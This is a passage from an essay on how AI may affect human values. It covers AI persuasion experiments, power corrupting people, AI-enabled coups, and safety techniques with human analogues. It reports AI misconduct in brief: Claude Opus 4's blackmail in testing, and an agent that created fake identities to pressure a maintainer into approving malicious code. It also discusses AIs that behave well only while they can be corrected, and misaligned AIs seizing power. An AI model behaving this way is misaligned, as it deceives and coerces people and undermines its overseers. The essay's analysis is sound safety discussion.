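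Manipulation would be less worrying if AI could persuade people of true things more easily than false ones. An early result was encouraging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent among people who discussed something else. In the experiment with a follow-up, it had not recovered two months later. A correction the researchers issued with their data in September 2026 reduced the main analyses to 2,044 people but did not change either conclusion.

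The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI that argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

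| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage unless the model had to be accurate. People also found the arguments for conspiracies stronger and more informative, and their trust in AI rose more after they heard them. Similarly, in the 2026 persuasion team's conversations, people were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

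Arguing for the truth worked better than arguing for the falsehood in two other ways. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The second difference was in what people would share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a practice social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points among those who heard the case against it, and rose by about 9 points among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, an increase that could be due to chance.

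Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it less able to mislead people, partly because it then often failed to argue for the theory and sometimes argued against it. GPT-5.2 usually did the same without being told to be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Developers can therefore give truth an advantage, but an attacker can choose a model whose developer has not done so. The small open-source model in the 2025 research became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o once a reward model chose its replies.

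None of this shows how long false beliefs last. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected what the AI had told people as soon as they had measured its effect.

### Changed opinions and changed values

Dai worried about people's values, but these experiments mostly measured opinions about policies and facts. A voter who learns that a new railway would cost half as much as she thought may start to support it without any change in her values. The AIs in the persuasion experiments seem to have changed opinions largely in this way. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in their effect.

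The experimenters did try more personal methods in 2025. One set of instructions told models to connect the policy with the listener's moral values, and another told them to draw out the listener's own experiences. Both were less persuasive than the plain instruction to be persuasive. But these methods appeal to values that people already have, so their poor results are weak evidence about whether an AI could give someone new ones. The donations are also ambiguous. The AI had instructions to explain how much good a gift would do, so someone who gave more may have cared about children just as much as before.

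Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance, though the title suggests some resistance. To test for a change in values more directly, an experimenter could fix the facts and ask people to choose between two goods, such as their own country's prosperity and the welfare of foreigners. They would answer before the conversation and again a year later, after hearing the best case for the other side. If their answer still differed from their first, the experimenter could ask whether they were glad to have changed. But as with the hooked user, being glad would not settle whether the change was for the better.

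There is therefore good evidence that AI makes it easier to manipulate people's opinions, but little evidence that it does the same for their values. The most successful safeguard in these experiments was an instruction to be accurate. It is unclear how to apply that instruction to a dispute about values, because fact-checkers cannot look up how much a foreigner's welfare matters as they can the cost of a railway.

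### Assistants that screen messages

An AI assistant could read messages before its user does, then block, correct or answer those that seem manipulative. The closest thing to a test of this is the corrections in the conspiracy experiments. In a second conversation, an AI told people that the first had misled them and rebutted its false claims. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, but the effect of the first conversation remained, so the corrections were not simply undoing whatever had come before.

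Correcting a deception would be harder for an everyday assistant. The correcting AI had information on which side the first AI had taken and which of its claims were false, and it reached people within minutes. It also moved people further than was needed to undo the deception. That did no harm when the theory was false, but it means that whoever controls such an assistant can also influence its user.

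Fact-checking would help, since people are bad at it, but it would miss the meat company's message, which misleads with true statements. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". They found that in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the conspiracy still rose by 10.7 points with the unguarded model and by 5.1 points with the model instructed to be accurate.

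A filter for manipulative messages will also make mistakes. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, and the filter blocks 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the useful ones, it will block 45 manipulative messages and 95 useful ones. About two-thirds of the messages it blocks will therefore be useful. An attacker who tries 20 versions of a message, each with an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through. If developers train the filter on its user's approval, it may also learn to block criticism, which is another form of sycophancy.

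Warnings are simpler, but they may not work or may work too broadly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, with instructions not to make up evidence. As the title says, it was less persuasive to people who thought it was biased. In this case the suspicion protected their mistakes. (Psychological inoculation, which teaches people to recognise manipulative techniques in advance, might be more selective.)

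An assistant could also limit how much reaches its user, and how fast, without judging whether any of it is manipulative. Making the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater reduced its effect by about 4 points. An assistant could do something similar by condensing long messages and delaying replies by a minute or two. People said they learned less from the slower AI, so users would lose some useful information. But this defence is much easier to specify than a filter, and the attacker cannot get round it by rewording a message.

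### Isolation and waiting

The most complete defence is to cut off all outside contact. Dai pointed out that this would have to include contact with other people, because anyone might be passing on what an AI had told them, knowingly or not. An AI can also pretend to be several people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an agent under test that created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

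Dai thought that total isolation would badly damage a person's moral development and preserve any mistakes they already had. Someone who had grown up in a cult and then cut off all contact would avoid further manipulation but remain under the cult's influence.

Waiting is a milder form of isolation. If most of an AI's effect on opinions disappears within ten months, a person who waits that long before acting on a change of mind will often have changed back. This could protect someone who is about to sign away their savings or join a movement for life. It would not help when a decision is urgent or when the attacker keeps in touch during the wait. It also assumes that good influences last longer than bad ones. The corrections to conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months, but the comparison is incomplete because nobody has measured how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

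### Preventing the contest

Shah did not see why Dai had singled out the corruption of values. He regarded it as one case of a general problem, in which powerful AIs do harm by competing with each other even though each is aligned with its owner. Nuclear war is a similar danger among nations. He preferred avoiding such a contest to looking for a defence against every weapon, although he admitted that avoiding it seemed very hard. He would have welcomed a technical solution that did not require different groups of people to cooperate.

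Dai agreed that AIs might solve the general problem if they were very good at cooperating. For example, two AIs might merge into one that serves both owners, in a way that each can verify. But he expected the terms of a merger to reflect the balance of power before it, and so to favour people with simple values.

Suppose two owners are dividing 100 units of resources, and fighting would waste 20 of them. If they are equally strong, a fight would leave each with 40, so they can agree to split the 20 they save and get 50 each. But if one owner has simple values and the other is morally uncertain, the first might win over many of the second's supporters, and a fight would leave the first with 60 and the second with 20. If they again split the saving equally, they get 70 and 30. The morally uncertain owner gets 20 units less than in the equal case, even though nobody has manipulated anyone.

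Dai's argument is a good answer to the idea that cooperation solves the problem, but a weaker one to Shah's preference for prevention, because an agreement that people reach before anyone has such an advantage would have fairer terms. The argument also depends on simple values being an advantage in practice, which none of the persuasion experiments tested.

A ban on manipulation would need a definition of manipulation, which filters also lack. A narrower ban could forbid training AI to change what people believe or value. Such training requires records of how much each conversation changed someone, and inspectors could look for those records without judging the messages themselves. Enforcing the ban would still be difficult, because the model that writes the messages can be small enough for many people to run. However, the reward model that picked the replies in the 2025 research was a version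 of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could in principle have noticed the training.

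## Power and human values

Gaining power can make people behave worse, even if no one has persuaded them of anything. One possible reason is that much of human decency is a way of getting along with others who can help or hurt us. If so, it may lapse in someone who no longer needs others.

Suppose two farmers each help a neighbour with his harvest. Helping takes 5 units of effort, and the neighbour gives back help worth 6. Both farmers also value helping him for its own sake, the first at 7 units and the second, who cares about him less, at 2. Helping is therefore worth 13 to the first farmer and 8 to the second, so both do it. Then both buy machines and no longer need help. The first farmer continues, because 7 is still more than 5, but the second stops. While both farmers needed his help, the neighbour could not have told which one cared about him more, because both helped him.

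*Why Be Moral?*, from Introduction to Ethics, quotes Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill his king and take the throne. Gyges no longer has to fear punishment, whereas the second farmer has only stopped needing his neighbour. Someone with absolute power would neither have to fear punishment nor need other people.

Human decency seems to have developed among individuals who depended on each other. *Any Animal Whatever* (Flack and de Waal, 2000) describes how monkeys and apes share food, return favours, make up after fights and console one another. It treats this behaviour as the building blocks of morality because it holds groups together. But the origin of a feeling is different from its aim. Parents' love for their children helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet parents do not love their children as a means of reproducing.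 Most people who became rich would not turn on a cousin they had always liked. Affection would have been useful among equals whether it outlasts our need for each other or fades with it, so evolution could have given us either kind.

### An AI that is friendly while it is weak

The same uncertainty arises with AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* distinguishes an AI that deeply wants to help from one with stranger drives that happen to match helpfulness in typical conditions. Both would be helpful most of the time, so people have to look at unusual cases to tell them apart. It lists blackmail by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, as one such case. The blackmail is a reason to doubt that the model's good behaviour is unconditional, but it reveals little about what the model would do with power, because blackmail is mostly a tactic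 for those who cannot simply take what they want.

According to the forum comment preserved on Issawiki, an AI that imitated human friendliness would also copy the way it breaks down when people gain power. The AI would behave like the second farmer because it had learned from people like him, even if nobody manipulated it and it never improved itself.

However, developers do not try to copy human character exactly. *Would more dangerous AI be safer?* points out that people are sometimes selfish, vengeful and corrupt, and that developers have decided to leave some of these traits out of their AIs. AIs might then become better people than we are. This is a fair objection to the argument from imitation, but developers do this training while they can still correct the AI. An AI that had learned to be kind would score the same in training as one that had learned to be kind only while someone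 could correct it.

### Leaders who divide money

Psychologists can test the effects of giving people a little power, though not absolute power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) used versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the others have no say.

For their first experiment, Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision. If a leader with one follower changed nothing, the leader got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could also give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which made the follower lose 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and made followers lose 180. Others had three followers, who shared any loss. Taking extra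 points always lowered the group's total. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader did so.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment lasted longer and gave participants a standard of conduct. Before anyone knew who would lead, participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent said the leader should take extra. The experimenters told everyone this result. Then 168 leaders, each starting with one follower, made 15 decisions in three stages. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third they also got the most lucrative option, worth an extra $3 each time. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and the same options throughout.

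| Stage | Took extra all five times, power increased | Never took extra, power increased | Took extra all five times, power unchanged | Never took extra, power unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 13% | 51% |
| 3 | 39% | 22% | 15% | 49% |

Most leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not take extra. In the last two stages, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same kept to this standard, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power.

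Bendahan and colleagues think that power makes people mind less about breaking a norm. In a simplified form of their model:

satisfaction = money earned − θ × (amount taken beyond what the norm allows)

Here θ is how bad the leader feels about each unit taken beyond the norm, and it shrinks as power grows. When θ falls below the value of the extra money, the leader starts breaking the norm.

But a leader could behave the same way without any change of conscience. If breaking the norm at all feels as bad to her as losing 100 points, she will refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150. The second experiment fits this explanation fairly well. The rise in how often leaders took extra was clear when the prize was bigger, but when they gained two followers it was slight and could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

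In the first experiment, having more followers made a large difference even when the prize was the same. However, when a leader took 50 points from a group of three, each follower lost only 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made taking the points feel less harmful. They add that real leaders are often in this position, since stealing from the public purse costs each taxpayer very little.

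The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people break their own stated standards more often when power makes it more profitable or spreads the harm across more people, but weaker evidence that power changes what people value. The difference matters for predicting whether someone would return to their standards after giving up power, though their followers are harmed either way.

### Whether character protects people

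Bendahan and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty took less at first, but found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power. Only 72 leaders were in the group that gained power, so they could have missed a modest protective effect.

They did find that power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone, measured in saliva. The estimated effect was more than twice as large for leaders with high levels as for those with low levels. Building on this result, Mead et al. (2018) suggested that power may corrupt by making people more narcissistic, and in particular by making them feel entitled to more than others. They expected any such change to be greatest in people with high testosterone.

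In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) studied how the effects of power depend on moral identity, which is roughly how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of a decision, and those with a weak one less aware.

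The two results could both be true, because honesty and moral identity are different traits, and feeling powerful differs from having power. Bendahan and colleagues criticise many earlier experiments for asking people to imagine or remember having power, because participants may guess what the experimenter expects and little or no money depends on their answers. This is a reason to give the Swiss result more weight, though the Swiss students were playing a game that made selfishness unusually easy. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) say that the effects of power sometimes appear paradoxical.

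Power may weaken both good and bad restraints on behavior. According to Management Issues' *How to increase leaders' moral authority*, powerful people are less susceptible to the pressure to conform that leads groups to ignore wrongdoing. The article also mentions 2010 research in which powerful people condemned others' cheating more strongly but cheated more themselves.

### Changing people or choosing them

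If power mostly reveals what people were already like, the remedy is to choose better people, but if it changes them, good candidates may also come to abuse it. Dai left open which of these is true. A third possibility is that bad people are more likely to seek power. If 10 percent of people would abuse a high office, and they are five times as likely as others to pursue it, they would make up about 36 percent of the candidates, even if office never changed anyone.

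Selection of this kind can't explain the Swiss results, because the experimenters assigned power at random. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, also gave leaders different amounts of power in an experiment, to test whether power affects how they reason about moral issues. Comparing managers with their subordinates would not have answered this question, since people who reason in a certain way may be more likely to be promoted.

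The people who end up in control of a very powerful AI will not be chosen at random, as students in an experiment might be, so selection probably adds to whatever power itself does to people. Screening candidates by how they behave without power could fail, because some people behave well only until they gain it, as King Lear's two elder daughters do.

The students' situation was very different from a head of state's. Leaders in the second experiment took home $59 on average, and their followers could not protest, plead or rebel. A ruler faces greater temptations but also has more to lose. Many of the worst things rulers do, such as starting wars and killing rivals, seem to come more from fear or ideology than from greed, and games about dividing money do not test the effects of fear or ideology. The students also knew they would give up their power within about an hour. The experiments therefore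 cast doubt on whether ordinary decency is enough to restrain a ruler, but they do not measure how often rulers become tyrants.

### Power that arrives quickly

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai worried about how fast people gain power as well as how much, since moral development takes time.

Gaining power slowly gives people time to learn how to use it. A woman who takes thirty years to rise from the shop floor to the head of a company makes her first mistakes while she has only a few people under her and a manager who can correct her. Someone who inherits the company at 21 has the same power without that experience. Societies also learn from experience. Seat-belt laws came decades after the first mass-produced cars, once many people had died. If AI brought a century's worth of new powers in ten years, people would have to write the equivalent laws before they had seen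 most of the accidents.

None of the experiments above separates the effect of how fast people gain power from the effect of how much they gain. That would require giving two groups of leaders the same final power, one gradually and the other all at once. The gradual group might not behave better. Bendahan and colleagues ran their game over 15 rounds partly because they suspected a slippery slope, in which each small abuse makes the next one easier. Leaders whose power stayed the same did not get worse as the game went on, so repetition alone does not seem to corrupt people. But small increases in power might still accustom people to abuses they would have refused if offered them all at once.

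Extra time also helps only if people use it to learn. A commenter on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey* doubted that most human overlords would care much about working out correct and coherent values. The commenter argued that moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people rarely seek out when they are safe and comfortable. The woman who rose through the company learned partly because other people could make her life difficult, and a ruler without that pressure might learn very little even with unlimited time.

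### Committees and constitutions

The obvious remedy is to avoid giving one person so much power. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo accepts that a committee would probably be less erratic than an individual, but thinks a larger committee would run into the familiar problems of democracy. He also doubts that democracy would last for thousands of years.

He is concerned with much longer periods than that. He imagined running his own brain for a billion years, which is ten million centuries. Suppose his values have the same chance each century of becoming permanently terrible. For him to have an even chance of avoiding this the whole time, the risk per century would have to be about one in 14 million. Psychologists can follow a person for only a few decades, which is too short to show that the risk is that low.

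A civilisation may face much the same problem as a single mind. Ngo mentions Alex Zhu's argument that keeping a person's values coherent is much like keeping a civilisation's values coherent, because the parts of each often conflict. A civilisation can lose its values when one faction defeats the rest, much as a person can when one desire crowds out the others.

If the risk instead starts at 10 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance of never failing is about 81 percent, however long the period. The question is therefore whether institutions can keep getting better at correcting themselves, and there are some historical examples of both success and failure.

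The Romans elected two consuls each year, and each could block the other. The republic lasted for nearly five centuries before it gave way to emperors. Venice used councils to limit its doge's power and survived for about a thousand years, until Napoleon conquered it. In the United States, the custom that presidents serve no more than two terms held for almost 150 years. Franklin Roosevelt broke it in 1940, and by 1951 the country had restored the limit by writing it into the constitution.

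These cases suggest that the powerful can be restrained for a long time. They are weaker evidence against Ngo, because even Venice lasted only a millionth of his billion years. They are also not a fair sample, since they are famous partly because they lasted. An institution can also survive without having acceptable values, as the Roman republic did while it depended on slaves.

Term limits also involve a trade-off. They remove a bad ruler sooner and leave less time for power to change a good one, but they put more people in power, any of whom could abolish the limit. If each new ruler has a 5 percent chance of abolishing it, the limit has a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rulers and an 8 percent chance of surviving 50. The danger is lower when abolishing the limit requires help from many people who might refuse. Rome's safeguards failed after many soldiers had become more loyal to their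 generals than to the republic.

### Rulers who no longer need people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, because AIs could do the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If AIs do most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent. A thousand copies of one AI would not replace the lost protection, since if one copy obeyed, the others probably would too.

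Rulers need people to work and pay taxes, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. *Alignment is not all you need* points out that the machines of the industrial revolution increased what human workers could produce, whereas advanced AI might replace the workers altogether. A ruler with such AIs would no longer have this reason to look after people, and they would have nobody else to turn to.

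However, the same machines could also make it easier to be kind. If the second farmer now has to give up only 1 unit to help his neighbour, instead of 5, his remaining 2 units' worth of concern is enough, and he will help again. Similarly, a ruler with enormous wealth might provide for everyone at a cost he hardly notices. He would have to care at least a little, and have no stronger motive to harm people, such as fear of rivals or pleasure in humiliating them. Even then, everyone's welfare would depend on his goodwill.

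A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought human coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody seizes power, rather than prevent takeovers by AI. Plotters have to trust their AIs to carry out the coup and cannot easily use people to keep the AIs in check at the same time, so the attempt would make it much easier for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves. The commenter granted that if AIs seized a country on someone's orders and then handed it over, this would be evidence that their alignment was working.

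Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious soldier would. Such an AI would have to disobey some orders from the people in charge of it, and somebody would have to decide which ones. A head of government who orders troops into the capital may be overthrowing the constitution or defending it, and the AI might have no evidence of which except that leader's own claim.

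## AI safety techniques that carry over to people

Societies have long used term limits and councils to guard against unreliable people. Several techniques that AI researchers developed for unreliable machines also have human versions. For example, researchers can train a network on attacks until it resists them, and people can try to train themselves the same way.

### Practising on attacks

Adversarial training gives a network this kind of practice. A program keeps searching for altered pictures that still fool the network, and corrects the network each time it finds one.

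The nearest human version is psychological inoculation. Someone warns people that others will try to mislead them, shows them a harmless example and explains what is wrong with it. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos, each roughly 90 seconds long and covering one manipulation technique. The examples were humorous and nonpolitical so that viewers would not get defensive.

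In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, some participants watched one of these videos and the rest watched one about freezer burn. All of them then rated ten social media posts, about half of which used the trick. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

| Trick | Recognising it | Judging which posts to trust | Choosing which posts to share |
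|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally manipulative language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

An effect of 0.68 means the average viewer did better than about 75 percent of the comparison group. For an effect of 0.20, the figure is 58 percent. The three smallest effects could be due to chance. The videos therefore made people clearly better at spotting a trick, but only slightly more careful about what they would trust or share.

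The researchers also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they showed some viewers a headline and asked which trick it used. Viewers recognised about 5 percent more of the tricks than similar users who had not seen the videos. This was just below the smallest effect the team had decided in advance would matter, but the videos may still be worthwhile at about five cents a view. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* describes a British experiment with 2,430 people on a simulated social media site, in which inoculation reduced engagement with misinformation more than labels marking it as false did.

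Inoculation against misinformation wears off, and Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. In one experiment, people saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about climate change. Without inoculation, their average estimate of how many scientists agree fell from 84 to 80 percent. Among people who had just read a text preparing them for such claims, it rose from 85 to 92 percent. The text's effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days.

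A game in which players spread fake news began with a similar effect of 0.78, but after nine days the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A video on emotional language began at 0.30 and was still at 0.23 after 29 days. (Maertens and colleagues nonetheless write in their discussion that the effects of videos lost significance within two weeks, so the evidence on videos is less settled.)

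Reminders helped if they repeated the lesson. The effect at 29 days was 0.44 for people who saw a second explanation of the trick after nine days, compared with 0.26 for people who saw only another warning about misinformation. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites an earlier experiment in which a game's benefits disappeared within two months, but lasted three months if people took repeated tests. A network doesn't need such reminders, because its parameters stay the same until somebody changes them.

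### More accurate or more distrustful

People might also score better on these tests because they have become more suspicious of everything. Suppose a woman's suspicion of honest posts follows a bell curve centred on 0, and her suspicion of manipulative ones follows a bell curve centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If she flags any post that scores above 2, she will flag 16 percent of the manipulative posts and 2 percent of the honest ones, a gap of 14 points. If a warning leads her to flag any post that scores above 1, she will flag 50 percent of the manipulative posts and 16 percent of the honest ones. The gap grows to 34 points even though she is no better at telling the two kinds apart.

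In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments on inoculation games with a method that separates accuracy from suspicion. They found that players had become more willing to call any news false, but no better at telling true news from fake. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, which cites their paper, warns that such interventions might do harm if they make people sceptical of news in general. Altay and Pfänder also criticise the usual score for mixing accuracy with suspicion.

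Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, applied a similar method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people more accurate without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis, which covered far fewer studies. The meta-analysis is the better evidence at present, although two of its five authors also helped run the YouTube experiment.

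That experiment cannot settle the question, because every headline contained a trick. A viewer who had only become more suspicious could have improved their score by never choosing "none of these". According to the review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, most studies took place online in Western countries, and few tracked how the effects decay.

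Even if inoculation makes people more accurate, it differs from adversarial training in what counts as a correct answer. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledge that emotional language is not always manipulative, and they used software to check that their emotional posts were suitable. Someone who had learned to discount emotional appeals might also have discounted the drawing of the slave ship.

A more serious difference is that the attacks in these experiments did not adapt. In adversarial training, the program finds new attacks as the network learns to resist the old ones. The inoculated participants faced posts that the researchers had written in advance. None of the five videos dealt with supplying many facts, the method that worked best for persuasive AIs. An attacker could also test messages on a model of an inoculated reader and send only those that still worked.

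### Asking several judges

Developers sometimes train several networks, called an ensemble, and let them vote, because the networks may make different mistakes. The human equivalent is a committee.

Suppose five judges each make the wrong decision 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority is wrong when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

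The committee therefore errs 5.8 percent of the time. If the judges all have the same weakness and always err together, it errs 20 percent of the time, just as each judge does alone.

Real committees are probably somewhere in between. Suppose one case in ten misleads every judge, and each judge errs independently on about 11 percent of the others. Each judge still errs on 20 percent of cases overall.

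| Judges' errors | One judge | Five judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 5.8% | Almost 0% |
| Half from shared traps | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Adding judges cannot bring the error rate in the middle row below 10 percent, because the same cases fool every judge. An attacker who can find those cases can make the committee fail far more often.

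Neural networks share many weaknesses, and pictures altered to mislead some of them usually mislead others too. An attacker can therefore search for mistakes in one network and use them against the rest. A committee whose members had similar educations and read the same news may have the same problem.

Voting can make a shared bias worse. Changing "saved" to "die" raised the share of philosophers who chose the gamble with 800 lives from 32 to 79 percent. If a committee of five randomly chosen philosophers voted without conferring, a majority would choose the gamble about 19 percent of the time if they all read "saved" and about 93 percent of the time if they all read "die". The difference between the wordings is 47 percentage points for individuals and 74 for the committee.

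Giving members of a group different wordings of the same question would help, because they would often disagree and somebody might then notice that the wording was influencing them. They should also vote before talking to one another, since otherwise the first confident speaker may sway the rest. Developers can prevent networks from influencing each other just by keeping them apart.

A committee also needs members who are right more often than wrong. After RLHF had made one model's arguments more convincing, readers in a study by Wen and colleagues misjudged 58.5 percent of its answers. If five such readers independently judged equally difficult answers and took a vote, they would be wrong about 66 percent of the time. On a question that most people get wrong, asking one person at random would be better than taking a vote.

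### Noticing an unfamiliar question

An AI could avoid many mistakes if it recognised when it didn't know enough to act well. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that AIs will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations, so they should learn to detect them and then ask for help or do something safe. He gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in its way. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Reasoning more carefully about that training would not show which is right, so the robot has to ask.

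Detecting these situations can be difficult. In the video game CoinRun, a program learned to fetch a coin about 95 percent of the time when the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators let the program hand control to an expert, and compared several ways to decide when it should. Established methods, including an ensemble, did no better than asking for help at random. All members of the ensemble had presumably learned from levels with the coin on the right, so their outputs were unlikely to differ when it moved.

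Two simple rules did better. Under the first, the program asked for help when it had no strong preference between moves. Under the second, it had a small chance of asking at every step, so the longer it played, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that the second rule worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall had been fatal, help would often have come too late.

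Plaut's team had more success with language models. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and told them to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Simply telling the models that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model assigned the scores. The experiment could not show whether quitting itself made the difference or whether any reminder to be careful would have worked as well.

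People can also wait before they decide, or defer to someone who knows more. But they first have to notice that they need to, and confidence is an unreliable guide, as it was for the philosophers who reported stable opinions on the trolley cases. Plaut and his colleagues found a more useful signal when they tested 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. Chat models tended to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, although the probabilities did not match how often the models were right. The probabilities distinguished correct answers from wrong ones better in more capable models.

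Nobody can read such a number from a person's brain, but someone could test a judgement by asking the same question in different words on different days, and treating a changed answer as a reason to wait. This would catch the philosophers whose answers change between the "saved" and "die" wordings, but not mistakes that a person makes consistently.

### When asking for help is unsafe

Plaut and his colleagues have proved that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are permanent. Their program has a mentor who shows it what to do in unfamiliar situations. If what it learns there applies to similar situations, its average performance approaches the mentor's and it needs help less often over time. However, the proof compares the program only with the mentor, so if the mentor would delete the creatures in Dai's game for no good reason, the program can do the same and still satisfy the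 theorem.

If Dai is right about human values, a mentor may be no more reliable than the program, and asking for help may also do harm. Suppose an AI needs to find out whether a man would like to live in a virtual world designed for him. He can't really answer until he has tried it, and afterwards he may want nothing else. The AI then has to guess or do nothing. Dai thought this kind of choice could paralyse a very cautious AI or lead it astray.

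In a later proof, Liaw and Plaut removed the mentor. Their program can decline to act, which always earns a reward of zero. It starts with situations close to familiar ones and gradually explores further. This works if the rewards for acting change smoothly as situations become stranger, with no sudden drop. The program also needs a measure of how unfamiliar each situation is, which CoinRun showed to be difficult to obtain.

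For people, doing nothing rarely has a value of zero. A patient may get worse while the doctor waits for advice, and the creatures in the game may go on suffering while the player thinks. Waiting is safest when the player can preserve her options, for example by saving the game, but she can't always do that.

A person who has to act can still weigh several moral views by how likely each seems to be right. Suppose deleting the creatures would free computer time worth 1 unit, but the player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would be a wrong worth 100 units. The expected loss of 10 units outweighs the gain, so she keeps the game running. Suppose she then comes to think there is a 20 percent chance that their lives are so miserable that keeping them alive is a wrong worth 100 units. The expected loss from continuing is now 20 units, more than the 10 from deleting them, so she deletes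 them.

This method stops her from acting on one theory as if it were certain. But her percentages come from the same judgement that is unreliable in this situation, and a persuasive argument that changes one of them can reverse her decision. She also needs a common unit for measuring wrongs under different theories, which the theories do not provide.

### Searching less hard

The AI that designed houses found its user's mistakes because it searched for the highest possible rating. AI researchers have proposed a more restrained design called a quantilizer. It takes a pool of ordinary options, such as houses that human architects might design, ranks them by predicted rating, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

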